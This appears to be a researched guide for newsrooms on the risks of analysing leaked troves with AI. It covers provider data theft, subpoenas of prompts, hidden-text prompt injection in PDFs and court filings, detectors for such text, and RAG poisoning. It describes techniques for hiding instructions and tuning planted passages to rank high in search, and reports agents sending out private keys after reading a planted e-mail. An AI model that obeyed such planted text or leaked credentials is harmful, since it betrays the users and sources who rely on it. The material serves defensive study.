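Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. They tested some of the keys in those requests within hours. Some keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thought the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If that is right, a promise not to store prompts could not have protected the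 requests. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention, which is supposed to stop a company from storing prompts and answers after processing them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the planted secrets travelled alongside real customers' requests, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

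Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, some sellers logged the prompts and tried the secrets in them. One person in France typed in by hand passwords from two prompts. A router had also been sending some traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

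The Chinese developer MiniMax attributed similar behaviour to its security monitoring, which it said had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties.

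Even innocent monitoring by an AI provider could expose a reporter. Someone planting a memo can put a unique link in it and wait for a visit, as Dragos did. The reporter may never click the link and may have converted the memo with Dangerzone, but OCR turns the printed address back into text, which goes into the prompt. If the provider's software opens the link, the planter learns that someone is analysing the memo with an AI service, and when. Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links after a request. A newsroom can prevent this by deleting web addresses from the text it sends and looking them up in the sealed original when it needs them.

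Companies that handle a prompt on its way to the model can change it as well as read it. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every request, according to *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026). Such a company could add its own instructions about a trove without planting a document in it.

A newsroom can't use these findings to estimate how likely its own prompts are to leak. Thieves looking for cloud keys might ignore a leaked memo, so memos could be safer than the bait. But Dragos could detect a leak only when somebody used the secret, and a spy who just reads a memo may leave no trace.

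OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts, responded by removing three of them and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which gives access to one model at one host. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of those removals were precautionary, and the tests showed no breach of the router itself.

### Can a court obtain the prompts?

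The subject of an investigation could also ask a court to make an AI company hand over a reporter's prompts. David Bodney, an American lawyer who has defended news organisations for more than 40 years, thinks the First Amendment's protection of the press should shield prompts in some circumstances (Howard Center, *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*). Reporters would have a better chance of keeping their prompts private if they were not parties to a civil case than if they were being sued for defamation.

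A defamation case may depend on what the reporter intended, and Bodney thinks a prompt written during the reporting could be stronger evidence of intent than testimony given two years later. The opposing side might read bias or malice into a hasty question. He compares prompts to e-mails and notes, and advises reporters to assume that a court could order them to produce anything they write. He cites no ruling on prompts, so his view is an experienced lawyer's prediction about American courts. An uploaded file is also part of a prompt, so a successful subpoena could expose the leaked document and any marks in it.

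Bodney recommends a consistent rule for how long to keep prompts, perhaps matching the time limit for filing a libel suit. Deleting them after receiving a threatening letter would look very bad in court and might destroy evidence that the reporting was fair. A zero-retention contract leaves the AI company with less to hand over, but it doesn't cover the newsroom's own logs. If the newsroom runs the model itself, a court can still demand those logs, but the newsroom will know about the demand and can contest it.

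### Choosing where the model runs

A newsroom can use an ordinary commercial service, negotiate a contract that bars the provider from keeping its data, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it.

| Arrangement | Who might see the documents | Cost | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | The provider and its suppliers, intruders, and courts that demand stored prompts | Subscription or a charge per token | The strongest models on sale |
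| Contract without retention | The same companies during processing; less should remain for intruders and courts afterwards | Depends on the contract | Usually the same models |
| Open-weight model in the newsroom | The newsroom, anyone who breaks into it, and courts that demand its records | Several thousand dollars for a machine, plus staff time | Usually weaker |

A newsroom that uses an ordinary service may not know which companies handle its data. A breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some conversations from the AI feature of the note-taking service Notion, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Another host, Together AI, had kept samples of customers' prompts for testing. An intruder downloaded them after the company's coding agent mistakenly published a login credential, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent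 Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

A zero-retention contract should prevent leaks from stored samples if every company that handles the prompt honours it. But an intruder can still read the prompt while the model is processing it. On 8 November 2026 attackers broke into a server at NEAR AI (2026), which disclosed that they could have watched requests as the server processed them, even those sent in confidential mode. Dragos recommends dealing directly with the company that provides the service, since each reseller or router is another party that can read the prompt.

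Running a model locally avoids involving these companies. The free programs Ollama and llama.cpp can run open-weight models on an ordinary computer, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work to remote servers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950. Dragos thinks most teams should host models themselves only for their most sensitive work.

By a rough estimate, a local model saves money only with heavy use. At 2.5 pages per document and 500 tokens per page, the example trove has 250 million tokens. If a hosted model charged $2 per million tokens, reading everything once would cost $500, so the local machine costs as much as 14 full readings, before electricity and staff. At 1,000 tokens a second, the machine would take almost three days for each reading.

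The larger drawback is that the model will be less capable. The companies with the strongest models generally don't release them for others to run, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on a small machine. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and the Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory. A smaller model can probably still sort documents by type or pull out names, but it is more likely to miss a connection that depends on several documents. It may also respond differently to injected instructions.

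Running a model locally is also only as safe as the newsroom's own security. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2 percent of which required a login. The attackers who breached NEAR AI got in through SGLang, a free program that a newsroom might also use to run models. Running the model on a machine without a network connection avoids both problems. If the machine is online, an injected instruction might still make the model send data out.

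Confidentiality matters little for official releases like the Epstein files, so a newsroom might as well use the strongest hosted model, though the newsroom's questions could still reveal what it is investigating. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, Lee similarly recommends Google's Pinpoint only for material that a newsroom doesn't mind sharing with Google, and suggests Aleph, another document search tool, for private data.

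When the source of a confidential leak could lose a job or go to prison, a local model is the better choice despite its weaker answers. A newsroom could compromise by using the local model to sort all the files and sending only a few passages to a stronger hosted model. That exposes less material, but a single passage with wording that was varied between recipients' copies can identify the source as surely as the whole memo would.

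## Text that software reads and people cannot see

Someone planting a document can exploit differences between what a page shows and the text that software extracts from it, wherever the model runs. They can add words that only the software reads, or keep a search from finding words that are visible on the page.

### Why a page and its text can differ

A PDF draws text with commands that contain character codes, and the font supplies the shape for each code. Extraction software ignores the shapes and usually looks up each code in a separate table that lists the letter it stands for. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the PDF standard doesn't require the table to agree with the shapes, so a page can show one word while the file's machine-readable text, called its text layer, contains another.

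PDFs store the text that software reads separately from the shapes drawn on the page, because search, copying and accessibility software need the correct letters even when a font numbers its characters strangely. Scans often have a text layer too. The page is a picture, and the scanning software stores its OCR output invisibly behind it so that people can search the file. Invisible text is therefore normal in a collection that contains scans.

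The most common way to hide text on purpose seems to be matching its colour to the background, according to *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025). Letters can also be transparent, or so small that they look like a thin line.

Other methods hide text by where it is placed. It can sit beyond the edge of the page, under a picture, or on a hidden layer of the file. Programs differ in whether they read such text. Murray placed some outside the page boundary, where a common extraction tool ignored it but ChatGPT read it.

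Files also contain text that isn't part of the page, such as document properties, annotations and comments in the code of a web page or e-mail. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) notes that such comments can be missing from the displayed page but remain in the raw text that software passes to a model. In a collection that is mostly e-mail, these comments may matter more than anything in the PDFs.

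Fonts can hide instructions more subtly, because nothing on the page looks empty or out of place. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a study of AI systems that assess scientific papers, used a font that displayed an instruction as harmless text that a person would skip, such as a copyright notice. Extraction software still recovers the instruction.

Some files mislead software without hiding anything. A file's drawing commands don't have to follow the order in which people read, so an extractor may go down each column of a page that a person would read across. In a table of payments, that could attach an amount to the wrong name.

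### What extraction, OCR and page images let through

Liu and Ming collected 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its displayed page, and tried them on 16 programs that process PDFs. Each one worked on at least one program. Nine worked on Adobe Acrobat, and 22 worked on PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser.

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026, using false statements rather than instructions. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of the 25 methods worked at least once in ten tries, and nearly all of those worked at least eight times. When Liu and Ming removed the discrepancies and ran the same prompts 1,260 times, no service gave a false answer.

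The companies have since released newer models, but the software that opens the file affected the results more than the model did. Three Anthropic models of different sizes failed on the same 15 cases. Of two programs for running models locally, Ollama passed the misleading text to the model in 16 cases and LM Studio did so in 17. Moving a confidential collection to a local model therefore protects the source but does not keep hidden text from reaching the model.

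If an assistant quotes a false figure from the text layer, a reporter who opens the cited page will see a different one. Omissions are harder to notice. If the page shows a name but the text layer contains something else, a keyword search for the name won't find the document, and neither will an assistant that relies on the same text.

OCR removes most hidden text, as it does in Dangerzone's conversion. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* makes a similar claim for CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which runs OCR on every Word and PDF file it imports. But the company overstates the protection when it writes that OCR captures only text visible to the human eye. Murray found that Tesseract, a free OCR program, could read almost-white letters on a white page, and had to blur pale areas to prevent this. OCR also makes mistakes, and it doesn't remove an instruction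 in ordinary type on a page that nobody opens.

Some assistants skip text extraction and give the model images of the pages. The web version of Google's Gemini 3 seems to have done this with short documents in Liu and Ming's test, where none of the 25 methods worked. When they added harmless pages before the misleading one, the methods still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120. Gemini had apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps to save money, without notifying the user. A newsroom can check its assistant with a harmless file whose page and text layer contain different words, but the file should be as long as the newsroom's real documents.

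A model that always works from images can still follow an instruction in them. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same documents as text and as page images, each with a planted command. With one attempt per document, images lowered the attack success rate in all 18 comparisons, but by very different amounts. When the command was to add a line at the end of the answer, GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 78 percent to zero and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 94 to 47 percent. Given page images, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough for a newsroom to run itself, still replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 78 percent of cases.

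Larger type and sharper images, which make a page easier to read, each raised Qwen's rate of replaced answers by more than 25 percentage points. Coarser images reduced the risk but made ordinary answers less accurate. Even at the normal setting, Qwen's score with images on questions that combined two passages was only 62 percent of its score with text, although three of the other models lost nothing. When Liu and colleagues allowed several differently worded commands, which an attacker could also try by planting several documents, images gave Qwen and Gemini little protection against added lines and changed formats.

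### Hidden instructions in court filings

The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants might try using hidden instructions. The article appeared about a year before an American court dealt with such instructions. He imagined a summary that ignored one side's argument and an automated check that approved a defective filing. Schlegel said he was no security expert, called the article a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

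On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in a Connecticut court with instructions in white, 3-point type. In them, he told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him and help reverse a clerk's decision. He repeated the instructions under the heading and at the end. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed that this filing and the next had more white space than his others.

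Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott's next filing contained hidden nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, he filed another hidden message, "hi :) i hope yo ucant see me", and a hidden link to a video, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). Elliott said he had hidden the instructions to audit the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke.

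*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from Spader's decision of 6 August. Spader did not believe Elliott's explanation for the hidden instructions. They had affected no ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but he punished the attempt, comparing it to a private message to a judge that the other side can't see or answer. Elliott may continue his case but must now file everything on paper. The penalty is mild, and it is also an effective technical fix because a printed page has no text layer.

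Spader cited an earlier Brazilian case in which software detected the hidden text. A judge at a labour court in the state of Pará was reviewing a claim with Galileu, an AI tool for the courts, when the tool flagged an instruction in white letters, according to JetStream's *AI Advisory*. The court fined two lawyers. It still upheld part of their client's claim because the employer had not responded, according to a document from OAB-MT, a Brazilian state bar association.

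The practice has since reached Brazil's Supreme Court. In September, Macia (2026) reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer who admitted hiding commands and said he had acted out of anguish. On 1 October, Pontes (2026) reported in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* that Justice Moraes had fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for hiding commands in a petition for a defendant in the case over the January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília.

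The white text in Elliott's filings is trivially easy to catch once someone looks, because it leaves gaps on the page. Techdirt says this of hidden text generally, but text beyond the edge of the page leaves no gap, and people who hide instructions more carefully may not have been caught. A court employee also handled Elliott's filings individually, whereas nobody will look at every page of a large trove. Spader warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector" and named an opponent's evidence as an example. Reporters often obtain such evidence from lawsuits.

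The law firm Alston & Bird recommends pasting a PDF's text into a plain text editor before giving the file to an AI tool. This would have exposed Elliott's instructions. But the reporter's PDF reader and the assistant may extract different text, as happened in many of Liu and Ming's tests, so it is safer to check the text the assistant receives. Either way, a person has to compare the extracted text with the page, which is realistic for a dozen important documents but not for a whole collection.

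### Software that looks for hidden instructions

Murray's program, PhantomLint, automates that comparison. It looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page, runs OCR on the image and compares the result with the extracted text. It raises an alarm only if suspicious words are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR version, so a visible instruction, for example in an article about prompt injection, doesn't trigger one. The comparison works however the text was hidden, but the program misses hidden text that resembles none of the ten phrases.

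PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made using nine ways of hiding text. It also found them in all 113 real examples, including 65 CVs, and did not flag six documents with visible instructions. However, Murray had found many of the real examples by searching Google for well-known phrases, some of which were on PhantomLint's own list of phrases. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well it detects unusual wording. For example, an instruction to leave a certain businessman out of a summary resembles nothing on the list, although a newsroom could add such phrases.

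To measure false alarms, Murray ran the program on 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false alarm rate of 0.092 percent. In two, OCR had misread letters outside the English alphabet, and in the third the authors had deliberately used very small type. The organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet the program found none. It is unclear from this test whether the authors removed them before publication or the program missed them.

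Each paper took 68 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, the example trove would take 158 days, though its documents are probably shorter than conference papers and a newsroom could use several computers.

CrackedPDFs is a larger test collection of 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 original documents. Hidden instructions are present in 9,774 of the files, and the other 19,548 are harmless. The harmless files include matched controls, made from the same originals as the files with instructions. Without such controls, a detector might learn to recognise traces of how the files were produced instead of the hidden instructions.

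The best detector combined a file's words with details of its structure, such as how much text was white, tiny or off the page. On 2,919 files not used in training, it found 971 of 973 hidden instructions and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hidden instructions found, was 0.960 out of 1. PromptGuard, an existing detector that received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the instructions and scored 0.390.

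A simple model that used only word frequencies classified every file correctly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not accept the result, because the model relied on marker phrases that their generator had put around each hidden instruction, and nobody planting a document would include those phrases. They had removed the marker phrases from the text before training the combined detector.

Practically all 78 false alarms must have come from the 973 matched controls, a rate of 8 percent. On those controls and the files with hidden instructions, the detector was right 95.9 percent of the time, which means about 80 errors, and only two of those were missed instructions. A collection that has passed through many scanners and office programs may well resemble the controls more than the clean originals.

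The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods that it had not seen in training. With acrostics, which spell out a message in selected letters, it rated the file with the instruction as more suspicious than its harmless partner only 42.4 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. All the documents were artificial and one page long. The test included no scans, and it did not measure how the detector would handle newly invented methods.

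Liu and Ming's own scanner looks for file structures that let the visible page differ from the text software reads, regardless of what that text says. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for converting the pages to images and running OCR. At those speeds, the example trove would take about 17 hours with the scanner and 46 days with OCR. The scanner detected all 25 methods, but Liu and Ming had written its rules for those same methods. A newsroom could scan every file and use the OCR comparison only on those the scanner flags, but it would miss methods the rules don't cover, because the files using them would not be flagged for OCR.

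### Why most alarms are false

The example trove has 200,000 documents, of which 10 carry hidden instructions. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of the documents with hidden instructions and 1 percent of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 real cases and about 2,000 of the other 199,990 documents. Only about one alarm in 210 is real, and checking them all at two minutes each takes 67 hours.

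The published false alarm rates give very different workloads. The table assumes that they would hold for the example trove, which is optimistic.

| Detector | Real instructions found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| PhantomLint's 0.092% false alarms, with 95% caught | 9.5 | 184 | 1 in 20 |
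| Best CrackedPDFs detector | 10 | 8,000 | 1 in 800 |

The CrackedPDFs detector has the highest catch rate and by far the most false alarms. Its F1 score of 0.960 comes from a test in which a third of the files contained hidden instructions. In the example trove, only one file in 20,000 does, so the same detector with the same error rates would score about 0.002. For half of all alarms there to be real, a detector that catches 95 percent of such files could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless file in 21,000.

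Running a second detector on the flagged files helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. If the second also had a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would cut the 2,000 false alarms to 20 and still flag about nine real instructions. But the same bad scan or odd font could easily cause false alarms in both.

### Harmless hidden text and how to rank the alarms

OCR layers are probably the largest harmless source of hidden text in a collection of scans. A rule that flags all invisible text would flag every searchable scan. Comparing the hidden text with the visible page helps, because an ordinary OCR layer roughly repeats the words on the page. Old OCR software makes many mistakes, but they usually look like misspellings of those words, whereas a planted instruction adds sentences that don't appear on the page.

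Failed redactions are harder to tell apart from planted text. If someone draws a black box over a name but leaves the name in the text layer, the file contains text hidden under a shape, and an instruction can be hidden the same way. Reporters will want to see alarms about such text, because the hidden words may be newsworthy or may identify a victim. A newsroom that indexes only OCR text will never find those words. An assistant that reads the text layer may quote the hidden name as if it were visible on the page, and a reporter might then publish it without realising that somebody tried to remove it.

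Some alarms will be triggered by real hidden instructions that have nothing to do with the reporters. Most of Murray's real examples were CVs, in which applicants had usually told hiring software to recommend them. A leak from a large company may contain thousands of job applications, some with such instructions. The instructions could still affect an assistant that summarises the personnel files, but they aren't evidence that anyone tampered with the leak.

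Reporters can save time by reading the most suspicious alarms first. These include hidden text that is addressed to a reader, contains a request, or names the people under investigation. A method of hiding that occurs in only one file deserves more attention than one that occurs in every file from the same office. When hundreds of alarms share a cause, such as an old scanner, a person can check a few and use software to compare the hidden text in the rest with what is visible on the page. Skipping that comparison would be risky, because someone could add a sentence to an ordinary OCR layer.

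A detector's scores can also help decide which files to check first. In the CrackedPDFs test, a randomly chosen file with a hidden instruction scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless file 99.8 percent of the time. If that held for the example trove, an average of about 400 harmless files would rank above each file with a hidden instruction, which is still many but far fewer than 8,000. Documents that a story depends on need checking whatever their score.

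Small changes to facts would rank near the bottom of any such list. In Liu and Ming's tests, the AI service Kimi filtered out most hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible code. PhantomLint wouldn't search for a hidden extra digit in a payment amount either, because it doesn't look like an instruction. A reporter can catch the error by reading the amount on the page, if the assistant has led them to that page.

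## How planted documents win places in search results

Whether an assistant leads a reporter to a page depends on retrieval. A forger can influence this step just by writing a passage that matches a likely question better than the genuine passages do. The passage needs no hidden text or instructions.

### From a question to a handful of passages

The software first cuts every document into passages of perhaps a paragraph each. An embedding model, which is usually smaller than the model that writes the answers, turns the passages and the reporter's question into vectors, often of about 800 to 4,000 numbers each. The software then scores every passage by how nearly its vector points in the same direction as the question's. The usual score is the cosine similarity:

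similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Each length, |q| or |p|, is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. To answer the question, the software gives the model the highest-scoring passages, often five, and nothing else from the trove. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

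Suppose a reporter asks who approved a March payment to a consultant, and the assistant passes on only three passages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector in this example has two numbers. The question's vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A planted memo's vector is (8, 15), which has a length of 17, so the memo's score is (3 × 8 + 4 × 15) / (5 × 17), or 84/85.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity | Rank without the memo | Rank with the memo |
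|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memo: "The finance director approved the March payment to the consultant" | (8, 15) | 0.988 | – | 1 |
| E-mail asking whether anyone has approved the March payment | (5, 12) | 0.969 | 1 | 2 |
| The consultant's invoice for March | (4, 3) | 0.960 | 2 | 3 |
| The chief executive's reply: "Fine by me, send it" | (7, 24) | 0.936 | 3 | 4 |

The chief executive's reply is the only genuine evidence of who approved the payment, and the memo has pushed it below the cut-off. The model now has an e-mail containing the question, an invoice, and a memo with a one-sentence answer, so it will probably name the finance director.

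The planted memo ranks higher because colleagues writing to each other leave out what they both know, while a forger can write the memo to match a stranger's search. The forger has to guess the question, but that isn't hard when the collection concerns a famous person or a payment already in the news.

### How often planted passages reach the model

PoisonedRAG gave the first systematic demonstration of this kind of attack in 2024. It produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time with five planted texts per question, according to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a later defence. Like most early tests, PoisonedRAG assumed a simple system that ranks whole documents by similarity alone.

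Many current systems split documents into passages and add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on six language models and three sets of questions. The attack produced the attacker's answer for 84 to 93 percent of the questions with retrieval alone, but for only 12 to 17 percent with splitting and reranking. Splitting scattered the planted text's signals across several passages, and the reranker ranked passages that answered the question directly higher.

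Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for systems of this kind, and it succeeded for 89 to 96 percent of the questions. Four existing defences brought that down to between 65 and 86 percent. Their attacker didn't know exactly how the target system split its documents, but could practise on a similar reranker.

Injected instructions are harder to get into search results, because an instruction to a model rarely resembles a reporter's question. Most earlier tests skipped retrieval by putting the malicious text straight into the model's prompt. In January 2026, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested the whole process, including retrieval, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They took 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, picked 100 ordinary questions for each, and added one planted document per question. They counted a success if that document was among the top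 five results.

Chang and colleagues found that planted documents never reached the top five search results without modification. When the researchers added a short string of words chosen to raise the similarity score, the documents reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and typically more than 80 percent of the time in the hardest ones. Preparing the documents cost as little as $0.21 per question. The method worked against eight embedding models, large and small.

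The size of the collection made no visible difference, so having 200,000 other documents doesn't protect against a planted one. Whether a planted passage appeared in the results depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine passage matched the question. It sometimes failed to appear when many genuine passages were close matches. Planted documents are therefore most likely to succeed on questions where the collection contains little relevant material, and investigative reporters ask many such questions.

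Once retrieved, a single document made most of 11 language models give a fixed answer to nearly any question. In a test on e-mails from the collapsed energy company Enron, researchers planted one e-mail for each of ten questions. A team of GPT-4o agents sent out private login keys in up to 80 percent of trials, while a single GPT-4o agent almost never did. Newer models may respond differently. Chang and colleagues also planted plain misinformation instead of instructions, and one document per question misled the older Llama 2 7B in 58 percent of cases.

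These results depend on what the attacker knows, because each string targeted one question and one embedding model. Strings prepared on a small Qwen embedding model put the document in the top five only 10 percent of the time when used on OpenAI's model, while strings prepared on OpenAI's model worked 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model private therefore helps, but not much if the model is popular.

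### Copies that look like confirmation

A planter who can add several documents can take several places in the results. If the assistant passes five passages to the model, five near-copies of a forged memo can fill all of them. The 20 forgeries in the example trove could make up everything the model reads on four different questions. The genuine documents would still be in the trove, but only a search that went further down the ranking would return them.

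Copies can also make a claim seem better supported. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reprints from different invented outlets. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 percent of 80 false claims with one report and 90 percent with three reprints. Llama 3.2 3B's acceptance rate rose from 6 to 71 percent. Both models are small enough for a newsroom to run on its own computers.

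Of Google's larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent after one report and 76 percent after three reprints, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted all of them when the three reports were worded differently. Someone planting a memo can reword it with a language model in seconds. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at about the same rates as false ones, since they had only the reports to go on. An assistant reading a leak about private dealings often has no other evidence to check either.

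When told that the reprints came from one source, Phi4 and Llama 3.2 barely changed their answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false. In an investigation, rejecting the true claims would mean losing real leads.

When documents contradict each other, their apparent sources affect which one a model accepts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and companies, each with an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. That preference is reasonable on the open web, but in a collection that may contain planted material, it gives an advantage to documents with a forged official letterhead.

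Repetition overrode the models' preference for the government version. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media version twice, the models switched to it, even if both copies came from the same account. When they showed it once and named two accounts that supported it, the models mostly stayed with the government version. The models seemed to respond more to repeated text than to the number of supporters. But Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in that study, accepted none of the false claims in the test by Metales and colleagues when all three copies came from one outlet. Schuster and colleagues asked for a choice between two versions, while Metales and colleagues asked for a verdict on a single claim, so neither result is a safe guide to how an assistant will treat a leak.

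The order of the passages matters too, and larger models give steadier answers than smaller ones, according to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026). Schuster and colleagues warned the models to assess their sources and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Giving one small model additional training as well as such a prompt cut the effect by up to 79 percent. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

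A leak of office files contains many duplicates, because people forward e-mails and save attachments. A dozen copies of one memo are therefore no sign of tampering, but they can still crowd better evidence out of the search results.

### Merging copies without losing versions

The obvious response is to show the model only one document from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Given all the copies, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. Given one document per group, it accepted 9 percent if the copies were verbatim, 14 percent if a language model had reworded them, and 34 percent if the rewording also added invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims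 fell by 10 points.

Finding the copies is harder than merging them. A program that compared overlapping phrases linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared names, dates and figures, which a rewrite tends to keep. This method caught 81 to 91 percent of the reworded copies and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of the stories that journalists had rewritten from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Officials who write up the same phone call probably add their own details too.

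Merging near-copies is especially risky in a trove that may contain altered documents. CyberBerkut's version of the Open Society budget differed from the genuine one by little more than an extra row, so a merging program would treat the two as one document and might keep only the forgery. A newsroom should group near-copies for the model but store every version, so that software can still compare them for signs of tampering.

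### Searching by more than one route

Some planted passages rank highly only because an attacker has tuned them to one embedding model. Hybrid search, which combines vector scores with keyword matching, can lower their rank. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), vector search alone retrieved the documents from one such attack in 38 percent of cases, while hybrid search never retrieved them at any of three settings.

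Other attacks survive defences better. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6 percent of questions. A reranker cut this to 73.2 percent, and adding hybrid search cut it to 67.3 percent. Even with both, the attacker got the intended answer 41.5 percent of the time. The reranker added 100 to 200 milliseconds per search, too little for a reporter to notice. Larger rerankers worked better but were slower.

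Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against either measure, so its near-perfect results may not hold for a newsroom that uses both. A well-written forgery could still rank highly despite them. The memo about the March payment contains the keywords a reporter would type, and a reranker would favour it because it answers the question directly.

### Reading passages separately, and counting origins

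A different approach limits the effect of each planted passage that gets through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question several times, each time from a different group of passages, and the software combines the answers. If the model answers separately from each of five passages, one planted passage can change only one of the five answers. In the simplest version, the software takes a majority vote, so the attacker needs three planted passages to control the result.

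This takes five model calls instead of one, plus the work of combining the answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises the method for its heavy computation and notes that free-form answers are hard to combine. Voting also fails once planted passages are in the majority. In a test in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), RobustRAG's accuracy fell from 68 to 19 percent as the number of false sources grew. A method that estimated each source's reliability and gave more weight to the better ones fell only from 74 to 55 percent. But a mailbox full of reliable messages can contain one altered attachment, which this method would weight as heavily as the rest.

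Majority voting works much better for general knowledge, where many documents repeat the truth, than for investigations. If one e-mail out of 200,000 reveals a bribe, four passages that don't mention it will outvote the one that does. A reporter would do better to see all five answers side by side than one combined answer. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to notice a fact that emerges only when two documents are read together.

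Counting independent origins instead of passages would deal with copies more directly. Four memos that all rely on one phone call would count once, however different they look. But grouping records wrongly can strengthen a forgery or weaken genuine corroboration. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured this effect by keeping the words the same and changing only whether the model received them as one record or four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

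Liu and colleagues also prove that software can't always work out the grouping from the text, because identical words could come from one origin or from several. E-mail headers, dates and folder locations can help tell the two cases apart, though a go-between who altered the documents could have altered them too.

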